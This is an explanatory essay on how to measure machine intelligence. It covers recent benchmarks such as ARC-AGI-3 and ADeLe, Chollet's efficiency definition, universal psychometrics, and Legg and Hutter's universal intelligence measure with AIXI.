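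The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they succeeded at least once in every family of questions. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the best of them, which reached 92.4%, as GPT-6.2 Astra. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80 percentage points.

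Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its errors at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The ceiling and the floor can therefore both be accurate descriptions of the same model. A single average score can't serve every use, because some uses depend more on the ceiling and others on the floor. A mathematician who can check proofs by computer needs only one good proof out of a hundred attempts, so the ceiling matters more. A company that wants to process invoices with nobody checking them needs a high floor.

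Kelly and colleagues accepted a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the 85.8% figure does not estimate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. They also required that people find the question easy and that a leading model's failure on it look absurd. The floor is therefore set by human standards, and people might do just as badly on a test of what is easy for machines. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

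*HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark for visual perception, also uses human ability to decide which questions are fair. It keeps questions that people can answer by looking and excludes those that need specialist knowledge. A separate final step keeps the benchmark hard enough for current models, but its designers do not consider that step part of a question's validity.

### Ten faculties and a human sample

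Google DeepMind's proposal of March 2026 is meant to prevent leaks and cover a wider range of abilities, but it keeps people as the yardstick. Burnell and colleagues drew up their list of ten faculties from research on human thinking. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
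- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

An evaluation would begin with many tasks that test each cognitive faculty. The evaluators would keep the tasks private, have an independent party audit them, and vary the format so that they didn't mistake skill at multiple-choice questions for reasoning. People would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile might put a system ahead of 99% of people in memory but only 30% in social cognition. A system below the human median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks.

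This is still a plan, and the profiles Burnell and colleagues show are of hypothetical systems. Few good tests exist for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and Google launched a hackathon to build the missing ones. Researchers have not yet shown how a weakness in one faculty affects practical work.

Tools also complicate the plan. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than how much it remembers. Burnell and colleagues would still evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may be impossible to separate. They acknowledge that a model can then appear more intelligent because somebody has built better software around it.

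The list is the bigger difficulty for a human-independent measure. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit the list, and some systems can already do things that people can't, such as sensing their surroundings with laser pulses. A system that improved only in such ways would have the same profile as before.

### Rating the questions

Zhou and colleagues published their method of rating questions, called ADeLe, in Nature in April 2026. They use the ratings to work out what level of each demand a model can handle. Eleven of the 18 rating scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday customs.

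The last two scales, atypicality and volume, cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the model is to have encountered something similar before, so it helps to expose memorised answers. Volume is the amount of work in one question. If a model gets simple sums right 95% of the time, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, even though the tenth sum is no harder than the first. A separate figure records how hard it is to guess the answer, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right.

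Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with a written description and three example questions for every level. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the 16,108 questions, which came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these questions, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

The team tested 15 language models. For each scale, they plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. They defined the model's ability as the level at which it would succeed half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding copies of the hardest questions would lower that score to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

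Rating the questions also helps to explain scores that seem to conflict. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's reasoning abilities lie between 4.2 and 4.5. The reasoning demands of a typical GSM8K question are 0 to 2, while those of OlymMATH Hard are around 4 and sometimes 5. Zhou and colleagues also compared what 20 benchmarks are said to measure with what their questions demand. Every benchmark missed something it was said to measure, measured something else as well, or both. A benchmark for medical calculation, for instance, mainly tested whether a model could pick out the relevant details from the text.

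To test how well the scales predict success, the team trained a program to estimate a model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's ratings. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, as would predicting the model's average score for every question. The program scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to make predictions from the text of the questions scored 0.79 on new tasks. ADeLe therefore does well on the first of the five checks, though on new benchmarks the program still put one pair of questions in four in the wrong order.

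ADeLe's levels don't depend on how other AI systems perform, so adding a stronger model to the study doesn't change the other models' ability scores. People wrote the descriptions and example questions, however, so the levels depend on those people. The volume scale is also anchored to human work, because it rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need. Zhou and colleagues chose only abilities they could describe in language people understand, so an ability nobody knows how to describe can't have a scale.

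The top of each scale is also uncertain. Few questions reach level 5 or above, and OpenAI's o1, the highest scorer of the 15 models, answered 84% of the questions correctly. To estimate abilities beyond the available questions, the team made each curve fall to zero at level 20 and gave that artificial point half the weight in the fit. A different choice could change the estimates, especially for the strongest models. All 15 models are now old, so the study can't show how well the method works on current ones.

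### Is intelligence the wrong target?

The case for benchmarks is that people can check them and that they predict useful work. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench because it could inspect every problem, test and repair, and nobody can audit a judge's impression of a conversation that way. But making a benchmark open to checking also lets its answers leak. Private tests leak less, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs them.

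The evidence that test results can predict a model's performance is good but indirect. ADeLe can predict answers on unfamiliar benchmarks, and Zhu's summaries of a model's scores predicted how it did on benchmarks that imitate paid work. Both predict test results from other test results, and a model that passes an imitation of a job may still do the real job badly. Burnell and colleagues therefore want companies to test a system on the actual work before they rely on it.

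Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, accept that evaluation should predict useful work, and argue that this is a reason to stop trying to measure intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence benchmarks: that a good system does well on many tasks ("generality"), that a fixed set of tasks can represent all tasks ("stability"), and that a real property called intelligence explains the successes ("realism"). They would keep generality and drop the other two.

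As part of their evidence, Dhar and colleagues report that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles, a well-known intelligence benchmark, don't reliably do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is weak support for their conclusion, because people may vote for a pleasant answer over a correct one, and that could explain the mismatch. Their comparison of models on more practical tasks, including answering questions and extracting information from text, bears more directly on usefulness. They find that high scorers on intelligence benchmarks don't reliably do well on those tasks either.

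Their replacement is a model's average success over a whole range of tasks:

generality = Σ Q(t) × f(t)

Here f(t) is the model's success on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q(t) is task t's share of the range. They illustrate this with robots that play three sports. Suppose a robot scores 0.9 at handball, 0.9 at badminton and 0 at polo. An engineer who tests only the first two will report 0.9, while the average over all three is 0.6. For an owner who wants polo 90% of the time, the same robot scores 0.09.

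Dhar and colleagues add that an average isn't enough, because one system may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They therefore propose a second measure of generality, based on how a system's successes are spread over levels of difficulty:

Γ = 1/S, where S² = ∫ (h − m)² ψ(h) dh

Here h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the success rate at that difficulty, and m is the mean difficulty weighted by success. A small spread S gives a high generality Γ. But a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a Γ of about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a Γ of about 0.11. The second system can do everything the first can and much more, yet it counts as far less general. The formula is therefore useful only for comparing systems of similar capability.

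Somebody choosing a system for a particular job may well not need the word "intelligence". It is less clear that scientists can do without realism about intelligence, because they may reasonably want to know whether the single ability in Zhu's study is a real property of the models or just a result of similar training. They can't determine this from an average over tasks.

Dropping the word doesn't remove human judgment from the measurement either. The polo example shows that a robot's generality depends on Q, and somebody has to choose Q. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but general-purpose systems have no agreed population of tasks to sample from.

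## Can a test of intelligence do without a human frame of reference?

Any measure of general capability depends on which tasks someone chooses to count. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that, for now, these have to be tasks within the human range. He reasons that nobody can measure intelligence over all possible tasks, only over a chosen range of them, and that people can't yet meaningfully assess any range except their own. He does not defend imitation tests, which he thinks leave the problem to unreliable judges.

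### No learner is good at everything

Chollet's argument draws on the no-free-lunch theorems, mathematical results from the 1990s. They show that any two methods of learning or searching do equally well on average over every possible problem. Suppose a learner sees the first three digits of a four-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the fourth. Each of the eight possible openings can be followed by 0 or 1, so any rule for guessing is right for exactly eight of the 16 strings. A rule that continues patterns, such as guessing 0 after 000, does no better overall than one that breaks them.

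The first learner does better only if patterned strings occur more often than the rest. To beat chance, a learner needs priors (knowledge or assumptions it has before it meets a task) that suit the tasks it gets.

The theorems treat all problems as equally likely. Chollet acknowledges that the physical laws of the real universe make some problems far more common than others, so a learner could in principle be good at every problem that actually arises. He thinks humans are not such learners, and compares intelligence with physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and basketball, but nobody's body is suited to the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People can find a nearly optimal short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than the simple rule of always going next to the farthest point.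 They are good at packing shapes in two dimensions, worse in three and effectively helpless in four.

This is a good argument for stating the scope of a measure, but it doesn't show that the scope has to be human. For that, Chollet also claims that the value of one scope over another is subjective, and that tasks relevant to humans are the only ones people can meaningfully assess at present. The second claim is doubtful, because a computer can generate four-dimensional packing puzzles and mark the answers, although no person is good at solving them. It is harder to say why anyone should care about the results, and the first claim bears on that question.

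### Skill per unit of information

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. Chollet concludes that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or practice data. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns knowledge and practice into new skills:

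intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p × G / (P + E)]

- ω is the value placed on the task, and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it.
- Σ adds up all the courses of practice that bring the learner to that level, and p is the probability of each. A learner that gets there only half the time earns only about half the credit.
- P stands for priors. It is the share of the shortest adequate solution that the learner has at the start.
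- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the learner meets in practice, as a share of the same solution. Information counts again if the learner failed to absorb it the first time.
- G is the difficulty of generalising. It is the share of the solution still missing from the learner's starting knowledge and the shortest program that would handle the practice perfectly.

Chollet measures all these lengths in bits of Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain card game well is 1,000 bits long, and the practice rounds reveal 400 of those bits. A newcomer starts with 100 of the other 600 bits, so it still lacks 500 after practice. A veteran starts with 600 bits built in by its makers, including 200 of the 400 that practice reveals. Practice gives it the other 200, so it still lacks 200. Both learners always reach the required level, and ω and θ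 are 1.

| Learner | P | E | G | G / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Veteran | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

By this measure, the newcomer is four times as intelligent in this game, though both play equally well. If the newcomer had to see everything twice to learn it, E would double to 0.8 and the score would fall to 0.56. A program that came with the complete solution would score zero, because it would have nothing left to generalise.

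Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, since they depend on shortest programs. Chollet offers the definition as a guide to designing tests and doesn't claim it is the only valid one.

The formula doesn't refer to people. The human frame of reference comes in through the scope and ω, so a researcher who gave high values to the tasks that matter to an octopus would be measuring octopus-like intelligence. The priors that Chollet wants tests to assume aren't exclusively human either. They come from the psychological theory of Core Knowledge, which holds that infants start with basic ideas of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet notes that other primates largely share these ideas.

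### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, the second made from the first by an unstated rule, such as letting objects fall as if under gravity. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule and needs only core knowledge. The test can't measure P and E, so it is designed to keep them low and roughly equal for everyone.

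For a few years this seemed to work. AI systems mostly scored below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its rules take people about five minutes to work out, up from 30 seconds. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a winning score of 91.25% in 2026.

Some of that progress may have come from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, believes that leading models have trained on many similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' colour code in its written reasoning, matching 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the tests.

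A small specialised system can also do well on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million weights, trained from scratch on the puzzles alone, that solved about 76% of a public ARC-AGI-1 set. That score matches those of some far larger language models, but the small model solves only grid puzzles, and it scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Developers can therefore raise an ARC-AGI-1 score without raising general capability, so the test fails that check.

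ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Foundation keeps 110 of the games private and tries to make each one new. The designers compared the programs needed to solve pairs of games. If one program could solve both games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, they treated the games as too similar. This comparison uses the idea behind Chollet's definition and needs no human scores.

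The scoring does need them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody solved each one, not that an average person can solve them all. On each level, the Foundation takes a middling result among the people who finished as the baseline:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

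A model that takes 20 moves where the human baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this rule doesn't penalize a model's internal computation. A model can consider a thousand plans before each move without losing a point, though the Foundation reports the cost of each run in dollars.

At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. Two months later, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported a score of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Foundation's analysis showed that models often mistook the unfamiliar games for ones they knew, such as Tetris. GPT-5.5 mistook one for Breakout and played it that way. Chollet's P counts only knowledge that helps with the task, so such misleading knowledge would lower a learner's score by slowing its learning.

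### One model, two scores

Scores then rose very quickly, but they depended on how the model was connected to the games.

| Model (2026) | ARC Prize's usual setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December report) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The July figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the September ones from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Gemini's from Faisal. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes the November scores, which ARC Prize has verified.

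In the standard setup that ARC Prize now uses, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, a "provider adapter", uses the same weights but also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts of a long session.

The Foundation had at first ruled out extra software around the model, because such software can contain its programmers' intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had designed for a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0% with or without the software. In July Chollet said that software incorporating knowledge of the test is unfair, but that general settings any customer can use are acceptable if the tester reports them and their cost. The adapter is acceptable by this standard because it gives the model a better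 memory but no information about the games, whereas the persona instructions in the Turing test experiments specified which part the models should play. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is therefore a real result, but it measures the model and its memory together.

The choice of setup can change the ranking. On the usual setup, GPT-5.6 Sol was well behind Claude Opus 5, at 30.2%, but it was ahead with OpenAI's preferred settings. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Argon shrinks from about 20 points to 2.5 when both use adapters. The measure therefore does badly on the check for arbitrary choices.

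The human frame of reference doesn't settle which setup is right. The adapter is better for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking one move ago and would presumably need more moves if they had only their notes. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, because it treats every model alike. But it also measures how well a model copes with losing its earlier reasoning, and much of GPT-6 Astra's standard score seems to reflect this. Raising the model's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its standard score from 38.6% to 62.7% but barely changed its adapter score, which went from 98.4% to 98.6%.

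Perception is a further complication. The Foundation took the 97.1% result as evidence that models had no trouble reading the grids, but one solved game shows only that the model could read that game's grid. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, governs results on the test. People see a picture, while models receive an array of numbers, so if perception matters a great deal, some of the early gap between them had little to do with how efficiently either learns.

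The human baseline also limits what the test can show about stronger systems. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer moves than people on average. But because a level earns at most 115% and a whole game at most 100%, a model that needs half as many moves as the baseline scores about the same as one that needs 10% fewer. ARC Prize itself warns that reaching the top of ARC-AGI-3 does not prove that a system has artificial general intelligence. Marcus (2026) agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and expects such models to struggle with open-ended real-world work.

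The Foundation designs each version of ARC-AGI to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so a version stops being informative once models close it. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, which will test the ability to invent new ideas, in early 2027.

### Thermometers before a theory of temperature

Even a measure with no human baseline seems to need human approval. If somebody proposed a formula that ranked a thermostat above a chimpanzee, people would reject the formula rather than change their minds about chimpanzees. This makes validation circular, because people come to trust a new measure when it agrees with judgments they already hold. The measure therefore can't be independent of those judgments.

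Chollet makes a similar point about psychology. Psychologists validate intelligence tests by showing that they predict things people value, such as success at school, so he thinks a "valid" measure makes sense only within a frame of human values. He adds that people are poor judges of intelligence unlike their own. They credit an animal with intelligence only reluctantly, and only if it does something they can relate to, such as using tools. They don't credit an octopus for its camouflage, which is complex and adaptable but not relatable. A measure that had to match such judgments would have the same bias.

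The early makers of thermometers had much the same problem. Before anyone had a theory of temperature, people trusted a thermometer because it rose when things felt hotter. But our sense of warmth is inconsistent. If one hand has been in cold water and the other in hot, lukewarm water will feel warm to the first and cool to the second. Metal feels colder than wood in the same room. Thermometer readings were consistent and fitted other facts, such as ice always melting at the same point on the scale. People therefore came to trust the thermometer over their hands, and used it to correct the judgments they had first relied on to test it.

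Choosing the liquid was harder. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can agree in melting ice and in boiling water but differ by several degrees in between. To find out which liquid expands evenly, one would already need to know the true temperature. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided this problem in the 1840s by comparing thermometers of the same type that differed in details which shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when filled with air at different densities. Regnault therefore preferred air, without having to know the true temperature. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, began to define temperature through the theory of heat engines, so that it no longer depended on any particular substance.

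The history weakens the argument from circular validation. People needed human judgment to get started, but they didn't have to keep deferring to it. A measure of intelligence could also stop relying on human judgment if it stayed stable when its arbitrary details changed and predicted things that human opinion could not.

Measures of intelligence are not yet as developed as measures of temperature. When Hernández-Orallo changed the reference model in his sequence test, Gemini and Claude swapped places in the ranking, whereas mercury and alcohol thermometers at least show the same one of two baths as hotter. Feelings of warmth also turned out to roughly track a single quantity, but judgments of intelligence may not.

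### People, macaques and rats on common terms

Hernández-Orallo's wider programme, universal psychometrics, is a direct reply to the case for a human frame of reference. It aims to test people, other animals and machines on common terms. Chollet explicitly rejects both this approach and universal intelligence, which scores an agent across all computable environments. In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published a measure that needs only one system's results and a difficulty rating for each task, whereas IQ needs a population for comparison. The measure separates capability, or how much the system can do, from generality, or how evenly it performs across tasks.

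The first step is to plot the system's success rate ψ, from 0 to 1, against difficulty h. Capability is the area under this curve. The second step is to calculate the spread S, which shows how far the successes depart from a perfect step, where the system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it:

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

S² = 2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²

generality = 1 / S

Suppose three systems face an equal number of tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10, and each solves half of them.

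| System | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Fails everything up to 5, solves everything harder | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

An average score would treat all three as equal. The formula also avoids the fault in the one from Dhar and colleagues, which rated a system that solved everything up to difficulty 10 as less general than one that solved everything up to difficulty 1. Here both systems have a spread of zero, but the first has a capability of 10 and the second a capability of 1.

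To compare tests with different difficulty scales, the researchers converted generality to a range from −1 to +1. The three systems in the table would score +1, 0 and −1. They then reanalysed results from several kinds of subject:

- On 23 mazes, 496 people had an average generality of 0.31, and it was almost unrelated to their capability (a correlation of 0.03). About 13% had negative generality, meaning they tended to fail the easier mazes.
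- On letter series, 48 people averaged 0.45. Two programs that looked only for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series and failed easy ones with other patterns.
- In recognising distorted pictures, people were the most capable and the most general of eight groups. People and macaques did consistently well on the easiest pictures, but none of the six neural networks, all now old, did.
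- Ten rats had to tell new smells from up to 71 earlier ones. Their generality was low, and the number of smells to remember was a poor guide to which trials a rat would get wrong.

On one set of tasks for learning systems, the machines were more general than people. Across the tests, greater capability didn't usually come with less generality, contrary to an old conjecture in psychology that general ability matters less among more able people.

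The rats' result may mean that their memories are uneven, or that the number of smells is a bad measure of how hard the task is for a rat. The formula can't distinguish between these explanations, and the same ambiguity would arise with AI. A model that is good at long multiplication but bad at counting coffee mugs would look specialised on a scale that ranks counting mugs as the easier task. It might look perfectly general on a scale that better matched what is hard for the model. Generality is therefore always relative to a ranking of difficulty. If that ranking comes from what people find hard, or from descriptions that people write, as in ADeLe, the test still depends on a human frame of reference.

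Difficulty scales can be derived from the tasks themselves, but the choice between them can be arbitrary. The researchers applied their measure to 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. On one scale, a flower was harder if more of the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. The other scale used the number of yes-or-no questions needed to classify the flower. A neural network had the highest capability on the first scale, while a much simpler statistical method had the highest on the second, and the most general program also differed between the two scales.

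The formula for the difficulty of the letter series combines the length of a program with the time it takes to run, which makes it computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity. The formula uses no human results, but part of the researchers' evidence that it works is that it predicted well which series people found hard.

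## Can intelligence be defined for any agent in any environment?

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter condensed this definition from about 70 informal ones by psychologists and AI researchers, then expressed each part of it mathematically, building on Hutter's earlier theory of an ideal agent. The resulting measure avoids choosing particular tasks by scoring an agent on every environment that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones.

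### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward (a number from 0 to 1), and the agent responds with an action. Rewards convey the goal because a machine, like an animal, might not understand instructions.

They illustrate this with a guessing game. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, that policy is right 18% of the time, while guessing two heads is right 81% of the time. An agent that kept count of the heads would notice the bias and switch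 to guessing two.

An agent's value in an environment, V, is its expected total reward there, which depends on how many rounds it has. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second is ahead by 936 to 900.

Legg and Hutter avoid setting a time limit by including only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how fast its rewards shrink. If the guessing game paid half a dollar in the first round, a quarter in the second and so on, always guessing one head would have a value of 0.5 with fair coins and 0.18 with the biased ones.

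The definition covers all computable environments, those whose probabilities a program can calculate. These environments can include chance, as the coin game does. Legg and Hutter note that a program could simulate every known law of standard physics in this sense, so the condition excludes little that matters.

### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers when k runs from 1 to 4, but its fifth number is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, so people who do well on them are using Occam's razor.

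The complexity K of an environment is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all computable environments μ, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only two environments.

| Agent | Value in a 3-bit environment (weight 1/8) | Value in a 10-bit environment (weight 1/1,024) | Υ |
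|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.113 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.063 |

B has the higher unweighted average, 0.75 against A's 0.50. But the 3-bit environment has 128 times the weight of the 10-bit one, so A's weighted score is much higher. B's perfect result in the 10-bit environment adds less than 0.001 to its score.

Legg and Hutter argue that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation should beat one that acts at random, because most environments contain some regularity to exploit. It should also beat Deep Blue, which can't learn even a trivial pattern outside chess. Remembering two rounds instead of one raises the score further, and so does planning two rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter leave open how well people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from human senses.

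The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out such a measure, because they give every problem equal weight and this definition doesn't. Unlike Chollet's measure, under which the veteran card player lost points for its built-in knowledge, this one ignores efficiency and counts only rewards. Legg and Hutter point out that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just for having a smaller brain. Learning quickly still raises an agent's score, since the agent misses out on rewards while it is learning.

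### AIXI, the highest scorer

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, has the highest universal intelligence possible. It starts with every program that could be running its environment and gives each a probability that halves with every extra bit of length. AIXI discards any program that an observation contradicts. Before each action, it works out what the remaining programs predict for every possible course of action and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

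If the two environments in the table were the only possible ones, AIXI would initially treat the 3-bit one as 128 times as likely as the other and choose its actions mostly to suit it. A single observation that was impossible in the 3-bit environment would make AIXI choose its actions entirely to suit the other.

Nobody can build AIXI. Hutter's later review, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), calls it a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm. A computer could approach AIXI's choices by calculating for longer and longer, but no general procedure could confirm that it had reached them.

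### A different language, a different winner

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the reference machine, the programming language the program is written in. In another language, the second environment might take 3 bits to describe and the first 10. The agents would behave as before, but B would now score higher, by 0.125 to 0.013.

Kolmogorov complexity appears in an exponent here, so a difference of seven bits, which would hardly matter for most of its uses, changes an environment's weight by a factor of 128. Using a language that needed 100 extra bits to describe an environment would divide that environment's weight by about 10³⁰.

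Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of language can bring AIXI's score close to zero. If AIXI, calculating with an ordinary language, chooses to go left first, someone can design another language that puts 99.9% of the weight on one environment, in which going left first earns nothing for ever and any other first move earns the maximum for ever. Measured with that language, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and an agent that goes right first scores at least 0.999.

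The same trick can give any computable agent a score close to the maximum, even one that does nothing. The designer gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once it acts. An AIXI based on this language would also do nothing, as long as it expected at least a little reward that way, so it would never find out that acting was safe.

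A badly chosen language causes only a limited number of extra mistakes in a program that predicts the next digit of a sequence, because the program receives the correct digit after every guess. An agent observes the results only of the actions it takes, so it can keep a false belief about other actions indefinitely.

Leike and Hutter call the languages in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness that would exclude them. Admitting only languages that translate easily to and from some standard language still leaves the choice of standard arbitrary. The rigged languages can also be close to ordinary ones. One of them needs only about 10 extra bits to run any ordinary program, yet it makes doing nothing the best policy whenever the expected reward for doing nothing is more than a thousandth of the maximum.

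Legg and Hutter had acknowledged the problem in 2007. They expected that switching between simple languages would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, because such agents can cope with many kinds of environment. This is plausible for languages not designed to cause trouble, but the proofs can't confirm or refute a prediction about what happens in practice.

### Random programs as tests

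Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried the idea on real agents. Their reference machine was BF, a tiny programming language with eight instructions, such as "move right" and "add one". They added a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol.

To create an environment, they drew symbols at random until they drew the one that ends a program. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being drawn, so the sampling supplied the weights without anyone having to calculate a Kolmogorov complexity. An agent's score was its average reward over the sampled programs.

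In each round, the program read the agent's recent actions and ran for up to 1,000 steps. The first symbol it wrote became the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next became the observation. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for too long. They ran each of the others twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They tested six agents, which finished in this order, from lowest to highest, when each run lasted 100,000 rounds:

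1. Random acts at random.
2. Freq usually repeats the action with the best average reward, and ignores observations.
3. Q(0) learns how much each action is worth in each situation.
4. Q(λ) does the same, but also gives earlier actions some credit for later rewards.
5. HLQ(λ) is similar and adjusts its own speed of learning.
6. MC-AIXI, a rough approximation to AIXI, builds a model of the environment and simulates possible futures.

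This is the order Legg and Veness expected. In shorter runs MC-AIXI ranked lower, because its more complex model takes longer to learn, while the others kept their order. Letting MC-AIXI simulate more futures consistently raised its score. This is better evidence that the measure works than the ranking is, because the experimenters were increasing a known ability.

The results also held under small changes to BF, such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, or having the program write the observation before the reward. These changes are much milder than the switches of language in Leike and Hutter's proofs. Legg and Veness find it somewhat encouraging that BF was the first and only reference machine they tried, since they had not searched for one that gave pleasing results, but they describe it as a single data point.

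No one appears to have published a run of this test on a large language model. The amount of computation would be one obstacle. Playing 10,000 programs for 100,000 rounds each takes a billion decisions, and a language model would have to process text for each one. Even MC-AIXI was too slow to play all 10,000 programs.

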